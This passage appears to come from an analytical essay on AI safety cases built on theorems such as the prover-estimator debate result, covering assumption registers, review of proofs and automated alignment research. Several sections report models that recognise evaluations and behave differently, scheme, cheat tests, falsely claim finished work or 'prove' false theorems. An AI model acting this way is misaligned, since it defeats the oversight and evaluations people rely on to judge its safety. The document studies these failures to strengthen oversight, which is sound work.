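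OpenAI has also asked for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* (2026) reports. Such definitions could specify what a developer must show before a theorem counts as high-quality evidence, or they could rank proofs above tests. That ranking would be a mistake, for the reasons VIPER and KRACK illustrate.

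### "Formal" assertions about measured scores

Current research comes closest to this failure in its wording. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes software that carries "formal safety properties" through the development of an AI system and assembles the safety case automatically. Each property has a record, called a Formal Safety Assertion, that gives its value, how it was measured, a link to the evidence and the conditions under which it applies.

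In Zhao's main example, the record gives an image classifier a robustness score of 0.85, which is its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that make small changes to images. The record is in a formal format, but the score is a test result. Unlike a robustness certificate, it shows only that AutoAttack's attacks failed on 85% of the images, so a better attack might lower the score but couldn't raise it.

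Zhao also gives rules for combining scores. For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, he suggests that a "conservative" rule might give the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair answers only when both models agree, 0.6 is the highest score it could achieve, not a cautious estimate. If the models fail on different images, both will be right on only 40% of all images. Zhao does say that other ways of voting may need other rules.

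Zhao's treatment of truthfulness has a larger gap. His example is a system that looks up documents and uses them to write answers. Under his formula, a truthful system must have accurate data and find the right documents reliably enough, but his software treats any system with these two properties as truthful. A pharmacy assistant could have both and still misread the dose on the page it found.

The proposal still has advantages. It records the conditions behind each score, which the summary for the hospital's board did not. It also allows for properties that change during development. For example, a yes-or-no check may find no personal information in a dataset, but Zhao replaces that check with a measured score once a model has trained on the data, since the model can memorise it. The software can also hold proofs. This makes the shared label riskier, because a manager who sees two "formal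 safety assertions" may not know that one is a theorem and the other is a test score.

### Borrowing a name without the practice

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers adopted the name of safety cases but not much of the practice. Their complaint applies whether or not a safety case uses theorems. If they are right, the record of the older industries gives AI developers little reason to use the method.

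Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and flight tests are only one part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases, they say, depend on the developer failing to find a problem at the end. They fear this could produce "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision people have already made.

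They also find mistakes in how researchers build the arguments. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument for why the evidence is enough. The hospital's safety case also lacked an argument connecting the 300 test questions to the claim that wrong answers are rare.

The criticism is fair of the early papers, but OpenAI's guidelines partly address it by covering training data, containment and approvals before a model is finished. They have the opposite gap because they leave out deployment, though OpenAI's November account requires a safety review at each stage from research to release. Feakins and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise test models rigorously and do not intend to produce confirmatory documents.

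Adopting the full practice would not guarantee much either. Ibrahim Habli, one of the three, had earlier found very little evidence that safety cases improve safety, even in the industries that developed them.

### Greenblatt's doubts about high assurance

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases in time. Such a case might show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. If companies build AI that outperforms the best human experts within about four years of his writing, he puts their chance of making such a case at less than 20%. They would need to have security against the most capable states and to rule out scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers.

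Even if all the evidence about a model turned out well, Greenblatt could imagine his estimate of the probability of scheming falling only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further argument that justified an estimate about twelve times lower. He doubts that research will produce strong new sources of assurance in so short a time.

A theorem could supply the missing argument only if a developer were very confident in its assumptions. Suppose a theorem rules out scheming if its assumptions hold, and the risk stays at 3% if they don't. To reduce the risk to 0.25%, a developer would need to be about 92% confident that all the assumptions hold. With four independent assumptions, that means about 98% confidence in each. No developer could currently claim this for the debate theorem, because its safety case still has no evidence for stability.

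Greenblatt also expects companies without a high-assurance case to carry on anyway, because producing one would require a pause of many years, which would ruin them. The pauses of 2026 were costly but far shorter than that, so they do not refute him. OpenAI stopped some training for weeks and cancelled a release, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

He also objects that the format harms judgement. Feakins and colleagues report that he criticises the "epistemic effects" of safety cases and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk from the start of development, and that he is really criticising how AI researchers use the method. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the similar worry that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages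 motivated reasoning.

In the same piece, Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the founding papers, answers that most of the value will come from clearer thinking by researchers. His example is a problem too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use. If a model turned hostile in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but a million conversations a day would include about ten cases. Clymer found such problems easier to see after working on safety cases. This is one researcher's experience, and it is better evidence for the value of writing a safety case than for a regulator's trust in the finished document.

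### When tests lose their force

Developers have had less reason to cite theorems while tests were good enough. In an early statement of its plans, UK AISI judged tests to be good enough for the models of that time.

Tests are now failing in at least two ways. Some miss what a model does over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic admitted in its stock market listing document that its models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026).

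A clean test record can lose most of its value as evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise tests. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it does not recognise, and an aligned model never misbehaves. If the misaligned model recognises none of 20 independent tests, it has about a 1% chance of behaving well in all of them, so a clean record multiplies the odds of alignment by almost 90. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, its chance of a clean record rises to about 82%, and the same record multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

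A developer in this position would have good reason to turn to a theorem about training. But the developer would still need measurements to show that the theorem applies, and exploration hacking could distort those measurements too.

The proposed laws would also give companies a commercial reason to cite theorems. A company that needs a regulator's permission to continue training may lose months if its evidence looks weak, and a theorem could make that evidence look stronger. Yet Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, a proof of alignment would not be enough for a regulator, even if all its assumptions held.

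## Can a register of assumptions prevent the failure?

Summaries written for a board or regulator tend to omit the conditions that the technical paper places on a theorem. An assumption register is a way to prevent this. It lists everything the theorem assumes, the evidence for each assumption, and the effect on the safety claim if that assumption is false. The developer keeps it up to date for as long as the safety case relies on the theorem.

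### What an entry contains

The debate theorem assumes that the estimator can use whatever the prover knows. At an invented company, the entry for this assumption might read:

- Formal statement: the estimator is a circuit of limited size that can call the prover's strategy at every gate.
- Plain words: the prover knows nothing that the estimator cannot find out.
- Where the proof uses it: in the soundness half, which builds the estimator by playing the prover against itself.
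- Evidence: both debaters started from the same model, and the estimator can read the prover's notes. We have not checked whether they are still similar after training.
- Test: tell the prover about a flaw in its argument, and measure how often the estimator gives the flawed subclaim a low probability.
- Claim if false: a high reward is not evidence of honesty, and we state no error rate.
- Person responsible: the head of training, by name.
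- Reopen when: either debater gets a new base model, a new tool or training that the other does not get.

Before the company tests an assumption, it should write down what the safety case will claim if the assumption proves false, because a disappointing result would give it a reason to choose a milder revision. The person responsible for the entry needs the authority to change the safety case, or the entry will record problems without affecting the case.

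The entry records which half of the proof uses the assumption because a false completeness assumption will probably make training fail visibly, while a false soundness assumption can make a failure look like a success.

### A register for the debate theorem

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents the theorem. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the theorem, so a register has to name the version it describes. The table below follows the revision, except for independent evidence, which only the earlier version covers. In the table, x is a question of length n, L(x) is its right answer, and ρ measures how unstable an argument is.

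| Assumption | Formal statement | Plain words | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability | One prover strategy gives L(x) and the right answer to every subclaim, with rare exceptions | The prover knows the answer to everything it claims | Completeness |
| Stability | If each subclaim's probability is off by at most δ, the conclusion's is off by at most ρδ | Small errors do not add up to a large one | Completeness |
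| Independent evidence | Whatever the other pieces show, each piece is right with probability at least 1 − ε/4n | The pieces share no hidden flaw | Only where majority votes supply the stability |
| Similar ability | The estimator can call the prover's strategy at every gate | The prover knows nothing that the estimator cannot find out | Soundness |
| Unbiased judges | Human judgement defines L(x) and decides the last round | People answer the small questions correctly | The meaning of "right answer"; the last reward |
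| Equilibrium | Neither debater can gain more than α by changing its strategy | Training has found play that neither side can improve by much | The bound on the error rate |
| Faithful software | Random draws are trustworthy; the prover gives its last answers without seeing the rest of the debate | The program follows the protocol | Soundness |
| Same questions | x comes from one fixed distribution | Users ask the kind of question used in training | Every average in the theorem |

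The second table has the remaining fields. The job titles stand for named people.

| Assumption | Evidence so far | Possible test | Claim if false | Owner | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provability | None for research questions | Ask the prover about subclaims with known answers | No error rate | Evaluation lead | The agent gets a new kind of task |
| Stability | None | Change several subclaim probabilities together and recompute the conclusion | No error rate; true arguments may lose | Theory lead | The theorem changes, or the prover splits claims differently |
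| Independent evidence | None | Put one flaw behind several pieces and see whether judges notice | The agent gives the majority's answer, which may be wrong | Evaluation lead | The prover uses a new source |
| Similar ability | Both debaters started from one model | Tell only the prover about a flaw | A high reward does not show honesty | Training lead | One debater changes |
| Unbiased judges | Judges are known to share biases | Word the same claim favourably and unfavourably | The agent gives answers that judges accept | Head of judging | People or AI systems join or leave the judges |
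| Equilibrium | One small experiment, unfavourable | Freeze the prover and train the estimator further | The rules reward honesty, but this agent may not be honest | Training lead | Training continues |
| Faithful software | None | Ask the prover the same last question in different debates | No error rate until we retrain | Software lead | The code changes |
| Same questions | None before release | Compare users' questions with the training set | The error rate covers training questions only | Deployment lead | New users arrive |

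Someone who knows only the summary of the theorem would be unlikely to think of the register's row on software. The prover has to give its last answer without seeing the rest of the debate, so that its last answers across debates all fit a single body of evidence. If the training program mistakenly showed it the earlier messages, the prover could say in one debate that an experiment had 200 runs and in another that it had 2,000, depending on which helped. The soundness proof would then no longer apply, although every formula in it would still be correct.

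The test for judges comes from a reader's question about *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the protocol. The reader imagined judges who always find favourably worded claims probable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it could lead the estimator to a point where the estimator must contradict either the judges or itself, and loses either way. Irving agreed that a systematic bias can make debate unsafe before the protocol has any effect. His example, which is close to the research agent in the sketch, was that many organisations plan to use methods like debate to automate safety research, and people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work.

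Stability is harder to test because real arguments are rarely written as formulas. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters see the textbook's proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater can offer a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural, as it would when giving research advice.

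Each test also needs a pass mark. Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, wants experiments on debate to test whether it gives the right answer very reliably. Many test only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, but a method can do that and still be wrong far too often for a safety case.

The equilibrium row would never stay closed in the sketch, because Buhl and colleagues plan to keep training the agent while it works. The developer would need to measure automatically whether the equilibrium assumption still holds, and set a limit at which the agent stops. Buhl and colleagues also warn that continued training could make the agent capable of new, more harmful actions, so the argument that a few errors do little harm would need a reopening date too.

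### What the developer could claim

Suppose ε is 1%. The revised theorem then gives an error rate below 5%, and a developer without a register might write: "Debate training is proved to keep the agent's error rate below 5%." With the register, the claim would be:

"If every assumption in the register holds, an agent trained by debate correctly answers more than 95% of questions like those it was trained on. We have no evidence yet that our agent's arguments are stable or that its judges are unbiased, and the first published experiment did not reach equilibrium. We therefore claim no error rate for this agent."

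This is a much weaker claim, but it is the one the evidence supports. The developer could still cite the theorem as a reason for choosing this training method and these measurements.

The claim would become stronger as evidence came in. If the developer established every assumption except that the judges are unbiased, it could say that the agent gives the answers its judges would endorse on more than 95% of such questions. That is nearly as good as the original claim when the question is whether a program contains a certain function, but much weaker when the question is which research direction is safest.

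### Older versions of the idea

Engineers already have ways to record assumptions. Goal Structuring Notation uses an oval marked A for an assumption, which the argument relies on without supporting, and an oval marked J for a justification, which explains why a step in the argument is reasonable. The A symbol makes an assumption visible on the diagram, but the notation doesn't require anyone to say what follows if the assumption is false.

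A newer standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, gives every claim a status, such as assumed, needing support or defeated. The links between claims have a status too, so a critic can accept two claims and still dispute the step from one to the other. *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) builds this standard into a proof checker. When somebody changes a definition or a proof, the software rechecks everything that depends on it, which automates part of the reopening field.

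In 2011, Richard Hawkins and three colleagues proposed splitting the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument covers how the design controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence and reasoning in the safety argument, with each reason attached to the specific link it concerns. Engineers had been mixing the two, which produced long arguments with gaps that were hard to see. An assumption register is roughly the confidence argument for one piece of evidence, laid out as a table.

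A useful list of assumptions can be short, as the one for the seL4 kernel shows. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the boot code and the hardware were correct. A buyer can understand these assumptions without reading the proof, and can see that the guarantee doesn't cover a faulty processor.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the main aircraft software standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to describe and justify every assumption in each formal analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data. This is stricter than Goal Structuring Notation, where an author can leave an assumption unsupported. On a strict reading, a developer who described the stability assumption but could not justify it would not have met DO-333.

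### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A register can't list an assumption that no one has noticed. The debate theorem has already provided two tests of how serious this is.

After the theorem came out, a reader asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the paper models the two debaters as having access to the same set of functions. The reader said he couldn't find this condition stated anywhere, and Irving conceded that "we failed to say the thing explicitly", having worked with it for years. He added that the result will not hold if the prover is a stronger or very different model. A register would probably have caught that the condition appeared only in the mathematics, because someone would have had to fill in the plain-words field.

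The error that the revision corrects would have been harder to catch. It came from the definition of stability, which a register written in 2025 would have copied unchanged. The definition covered only estimates that stay within ε of the truth after every possible sequence of earlier draws. But the estimator can use earlier draws, so its mistakes can come in groups.

In the earlier argument, all three subclaims are true and any two are enough to support the conclusion. If the estimator gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the draws are independent, the conclusion fails 0.03% of the time. If false draws always come in pairs, the conclusion fails 1.5% of the time, about 50 times as often, even though each subclaim still has a 99% chance overall. The old definition excluded this case because, once one subclaim is drawn as false, the estimate for the next is far from the truth.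 The revised definition limits only the overall error in each subclaim, so it includes this case.

The revision also changes what the stability row should record. An argument either met or failed the 2025 condition, but under the revision stability is a matter of degree, measured by ρ. The argument from three subclaims has a ρ of 1.5, while an argument with ten steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 10. An honest prover can count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With five levels, that is about 1/11 for the first argument and one in a million for the second, which is probably too little to train on. A developer who wrote "stable: yes" in 2025 would now need to measure ρ.

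A machine-checked proof would probably have exposed the mistake, because a proof checker rejects a step that doesn't follow from the stated conditions. The checker can't detect what the whole model leaves out, such as the key installation missing from the Wi-Fi proof. At best, a register can address such omissions with a row for the assumption that it is complete. Buhl and colleagues include a claim of this kind, that there are no further reasons why the full debate process might fail to find the truth. They would support it with evidence of enough red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find failures. For a register, that evidence would be a record of who looked for missing assumptions, how long they spent and what they found.

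### Paperwork and shared causes

A complete register can still be useless. The Nimrod inquiry criticised consultants for producing safety diagrams several yards long that became an end in themselves, and the same could happen to a table with eight fields per assumption. Software helps only with the clerical part. The tool that Nemouchi and colleagues built reports an error if an argument cites a claim that doesn't exist, but the standard behind it lets an author mark a claim as axiomatic, meaning that it needs no further support. An author could therefore mark a claim of stability as axiomatic, and the tool would accept it.

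Decision-makers may also skip the register, as biologists seem to skip papers full of equations. The developer can reduce this risk by putting the untested assumptions in the same sentence as the claim, as in the rewritten version above. A sentence usually has room for the two or three assumptions that matter most, but not for eight.

Giving each assumption its own row can also make the assumptions look more independent than they are. A prover that deliberately held back in training might also hold back during the tests for provability, similar ability and equilibrium, and pass them for that reason. Passing all three would then be hardly better evidence than passing one. The register should therefore list shared causes next to the rows they affect. For debate, the most important shared cause is a common base model, because the debaters and the AI systems that imitate human judges may all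 have the same blind spots.

### Do such lists change decisions?

No one appears to have tested whether a register of assumptions changes a decision to release a system. The ε registry for differential privacy was only a proposal. The available evidence is about research decisions. seL4's list of assumptions included the compiler, and later work removed that assumption for some processors, though the team might have done this without a list.

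UK AISI has published a list of open problems in debate that is close to a register of assumptions. It includes the easily missed requirement that the prover estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. Irving has invited outside researchers to collaborate and to apply for grants of up to £200,000. This suggests that a list of weak points can attract people and money, but a company wanting to release a model has different incentives from an institute looking for research problems.

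A company could check its register by counting how often an entry has changed a claim, prompted a test or delayed a release. If no entry has done so after a year of use, the register is probably only paperwork.

### Capping the claim

A stronger safeguard would be a capping rule, under which the safety case's claim can be no stronger than the weakest "claim if false" among the register's untested assumptions. If several untested assumptions could fail together and do more damage than any one alone, the developer instead uses the claim that would still hold if they failed together. An assumption counts as tested only if the test would probably have given a different result had the assumption been false.

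The theorem bounds the pharmacy assistant's risk of causing a death at one in a million if its four assumptions hold, and the risk is taken to be 5% if any of them is false. Suppose the company has tested three assumptions and is 99% confident in each, but has not tested the fourth, that the assistant behaves in use as it did in training. The cap keeps the stated risk at 5% until the company tests that assumption. The company doesn't have to invent a probability that the assumption holds, although the 5% is still a guess.

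The cap should not be the only rule. If the company tests the fourth assumption and becomes 99% confident in it too, the cap no longer applies, but the remaining doubts still leave a risk of about 0.2%. If the company then went back to claiming "one in a million", it would repeat the original mistake.

The main drawback of the rule is that it leaves out what people reasonably believe about untested assumptions. If the engineers are 90% confident in the fourth assumption, their estimate of the overall risk is about 0.6%, an eighth of the capped figure. If the hospital's current way of answering questions has a 2% risk of causing a death, the hospital should adopt the assistant based on the engineers' estimate, but the cap would lead it to refuse.

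For some assumptions, the developer can measure how far the system falls short and set the cap accordingly. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* proposes this for majority votes. An auditor with estimates of the error rate and correlation would calculate the worst failure rate consistent with those estimates, and refuse to rely on the vote if it was too high. With a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, the worst case is about 5%, however many votes the prover adds. The developer could then claim about 95% reliability for the vote, rather than near certainty or nothing.

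Other assumptions may never pass a test. Nobody can fully check whether judges are unbiased on questions whose answers are unknown, so the cap might permanently prevent a safety case from claiming an error rate for the questions where debate would be most useful. The rule also gives a developer a reason not to look for new assumptions, since each one it adds weakens the claim until somebody tests it. People outside the development team would therefore need the right to add rows to the register.

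The same rule should apply to other kinds of evidence. A developer whose theorem is limited by the cap could drop it and cite clean test results, which are evidence of safety only if the model did not recognise the tests. If only theorems needed a register, the developer would be better off with evidence whose assumptions nobody had written down.

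## Who should check the theorem, and can they?

Outsiders who add rows to an assumption register have to know what to look for, and hardly anyone knows enough to check everything a theorem depends on. Reviewers must check whether the proof is correct, whether the formal statement matches the claim in the safety case, and whether the real system meets the assumptions.

A complexity theorist could check the proof of the debate theorem, but that would not show whether the agent's arguments are stable, as the theorem assumes. Checking the statement takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the agent's work, because the theorem counts an answer as correct if it agrees with human judgement, while the company may want to claim that the answer is true. Checking the assumptions takes engineers with access to the agent and its training records, and people who know how to measure bias in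 judges.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A computer can do much of the complexity theorist's job. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions and the rules of logic. A reviewer still has to confirm that the code adds no axioms and never uses "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing step. Proof checkers can have faults, as the study of verified distributed systems found, but they are much less likely to miss a gap than a human referee is.

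Lean checks only the Lean proof, which may differ from the proof in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that pairs a true claim with a false proof. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the written proof was right.

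Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can ever predict an infinite speed. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker, because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and do not say that the paper's proof is wrong, but they conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

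If a developer's safety case cites only the main theorem, a valid Lean proof of that theorem is enough, even if the written proof contains a mistake. But the developer may also cite a lemma or a number from the paper, which the Lean proof may not cover. For example, the debate paper originally stated an error rate of 4ε but proved 5ε. If someone had checked the 5ε version in Lean, a safety case that quoted 4ε as "machine-checked" would have been wrong.

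Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can reliably translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But a reviewer of a safety case only has to compare one formal statement with one claim, and AI can help with that. ChatGPT found the extra derivative in under four minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues had shown it where to look by saying they were worried about the lemma.

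### A loophole in a million-dollar problem

A theorem can match its formal statement exactly and still not answer the question people cared about. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as officially stated in 2000. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that one option in that statement allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a contrived force. Most experts wanted to know whether the equations break down without such a force, and three mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot answer that question.

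The solution meets the official terms, and one mathematician told Howlett that including a force makes sense because all real fluids are subject to one. Someone reviewing only the proof would have had no reason to object. A leading mathematician wrote the problem statement, and experts had 26 years to study it. A company's definition of "honest" or "safe" may be a few months old and have only a handful of readers, so a convenient loophole would be easier to miss.

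Contradictory assumptions are an extreme case. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that an agent is safe even if the assumptions can't all be true. Nayebi's guarantee of benefit over many rounds comes close to this, because it requires the average safe round to earn the highest possible score. A reviewer can ask the developer for an example of a system that meets every assumption, preferably one that resembles the real system. If the developer can't describe one, the theorem may not apply to any system.

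Rushby wants reviewers to test an argument by switching premises off. He also proposed keeping each premise off until a reviewer accepts the evidence for it. Under this rule, the software could not derive an error rate from the debate theorem until a reviewer had accepted the evidence for stability. The reviewer could still accept bad evidence, but there would be a record of who had accepted it.

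### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

The best-known study of how well people review safety arguments is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. They chose three published safety cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow: one for flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, one for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and one for managing Europe's airspace as a whole. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on which of their objections were right.

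They found fallacies in all three cases. The airspace case, for instance, argued that the whole was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next. This table gives the number of fallacies each reviewer found. It leaves out one objection that both later withdrew, and the overlap follows from the published totals:

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Total |
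|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only eight of the 45 were caught by both reviewers. They differed partly because the aircraft separation case repeated one faulty inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. If the repeated inference counts once, the total falls to 31, of which both reviewers found five, so the overlap is about as small as before.

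The small overlap between the reviewers' findings suggests that both missed many fallacies. With the repeated inference counted once, A found five of B's 12 fallacies, or 42%, and B found five of A's 24, or 21%. If these rates held for all the fallacies in the three cases, there would be about 58, and the two reviewers together would have found just over half of them. At the average of the two rates, finding 90% would take seven reviewers.

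Seven is only a rough guide. The calculation assumes that each reviewer's misses are independent, but some flaws are hard for everyone to see, which would raise the number. Some of the 31 may also be trivial, since Greenwell and colleagues were judging the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. They did not set out to measure reviewer agreement, and two reviewers are a tiny sample. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on one reviewer. Training may matter too. Reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies in the aircraft separation case, and Greenwell and colleagues think this may be because A had more background in logic and argument.

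The study led to a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. One is oversimplification, which Greenwell and colleagues define as citing evidence from a model without showing that the model matches the real system. Citing a theorem in a safety case without checking its assumptions is an example. Greenwell and colleagues left purely logical mistakes off the list, partly because computers can check deductive arguments. Reviewers who have Lean could therefore spend most of their time on the fallacies on the list. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, observe that people review safety arguments by hand, which requires expensive expertise.

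### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Reviewers who work through a safety case in the order it was written tend to consider only the dangers that its developer thought of. A countercase gives them a different task. It is an argued case that the system is unsafe, with its own claims and evidence. A defeater casts doubt on one claim, while a countercase has to connect a flaw to the harm it would cause. For the AI research agent, it might look like this:

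- Top claim: within a year, the agent will lead the company to deploy an unsafe model.
  - Claim 1: the judges prefer optimistic reports about safety.
    - Evidence: they approved a flawed safety method more often when the report sounded confident.
  - Claim 2: training has taught the agent to write such reports.
    - Evidence: its reports became more optimistic during training, although the experiments did not improve.
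  - Claim 3: staff act on the reports without repeating the experiments.
    - Evidence: they repeated three of the last 50.

This countercase could succeed even if the debate theorem is correct. The company might have listed biased judges among its untested assumptions, but the countercase shows how such judges could lead to a disaster. It also shows that repeating more experiments might prevent that disaster. A countercase accompanies the safety case, whereas a risk case would replace it.

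A team's failure to write a convincing countercase is useful evidence of safety only if the team was good enough to succeed against an unsafe system. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is unsafe. A strong team would build a convincing countercase against 70% of unsafe agents and, by mistake, against 20% of safe ones. If that team fails, the board should lower its estimate to about 4%. If a weak team would succeed against only 20% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones, its failure should lower the estimate only to about 9%. A regulator could find out how strong a team is by planting flaws in a practice safety case. The team should also have the same access to the agent as the developer, and its pay should not depend on which side wins.

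### When AI systems write the theory

AI agents are beginning to do alignment research and may soon produce more of it than people can review. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. This would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming. The paper argues that this assessment could be convincing and catastrophically wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it.

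The assessment can go wrong in two ways. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research contains a mistake that nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, every piece is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the pieces share a weakness that the assessors overlook. For example, ten papers might each give a reason to think the next agent is not scheming, but if all ten reasons depend on the same theory of how agents behave, they may all fail if that theory is wrong.

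Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem. If you toss two coins and then turn a third to show heads if the first two match and tails if they don't, any two of the three coins look independent, but anyone who sees two of them knows the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can be connected this way.

People make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI system's mistakes may be harder to catch. First, if developers train agents on human approval, optimisation pressure removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Second, agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Third, agents with the same weights and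 training data are likely to repeat each other's errors. Fourth, agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and connections between results are hard to trace. Finally, the solution to alignment might depend on concepts that people can't understand.

In most sciences, later experiments expose overoptimistic assessments, but in this plan the experiment that does so could be the release of a dangerous agent.

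This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement, though Bowkis and colleagues cite some early signs. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The argument is strongest for work that people judge poorly and weaker where the result doesn't depend on human opinion.

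*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the easier kind of work. AI agents looked for training methods that reduced ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The true rate could be higher because this figure includes only detected cheating.

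Three of the four people who wrote the Bowkis paper had also written the debate safety case. In the new paper they say that debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Even if the debate theorem applied to an agent, a developer could not assume that the agent would correctly combine the evidence for its successor.

### Convincing proofs that are wrong

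Mathematics provides the best evidence on how well experts can check theory written by AI. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects problems that its contributors have solved but not published, and has referees grade AI systems' answers to them. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote each one, and at least two experts read every solution. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed.

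The referees noticed that the failed solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, citing "standard arguments" or papers that did not contain the result. Optimisation pressure would produce roughly this pattern, because a reader who sees careful routine work may trust the rest. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, which is that models have seen the routine steps many times in training and the new ones hardly at all. Either way, a reviewer of AI-written theory should start with the hardest step.

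Expert referees don't always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the 39 solutions to test automatic checkers. After dropping one system whose proofs were full of errors, it kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30, 13 flawed and three correct. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, but the referees were specialists grading short proofs in their own fields.

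AI systems have improved since then. In the third batch, which First Proof released in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems and ProofCouncil solved nine (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). One system built on Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A wrong proof could now score below zero, to reflect the time referees waste on it, while a blank answer scored zero. A similar rule might help with safety cases, where a developer currently loses little by adding another doubtful argument.

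AI systems can also write convincing proofs of false statements. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes BrokenMath, a 2025 test that gave models theorems altered to be false. The strongest model "proved" them about 29% of the time instead of pointing out the error. Newer models may do better. The same paper reports that AI graders have given nearly perfect marks to false derivations, so a developer should not rely on a second model to check the first model's proof.

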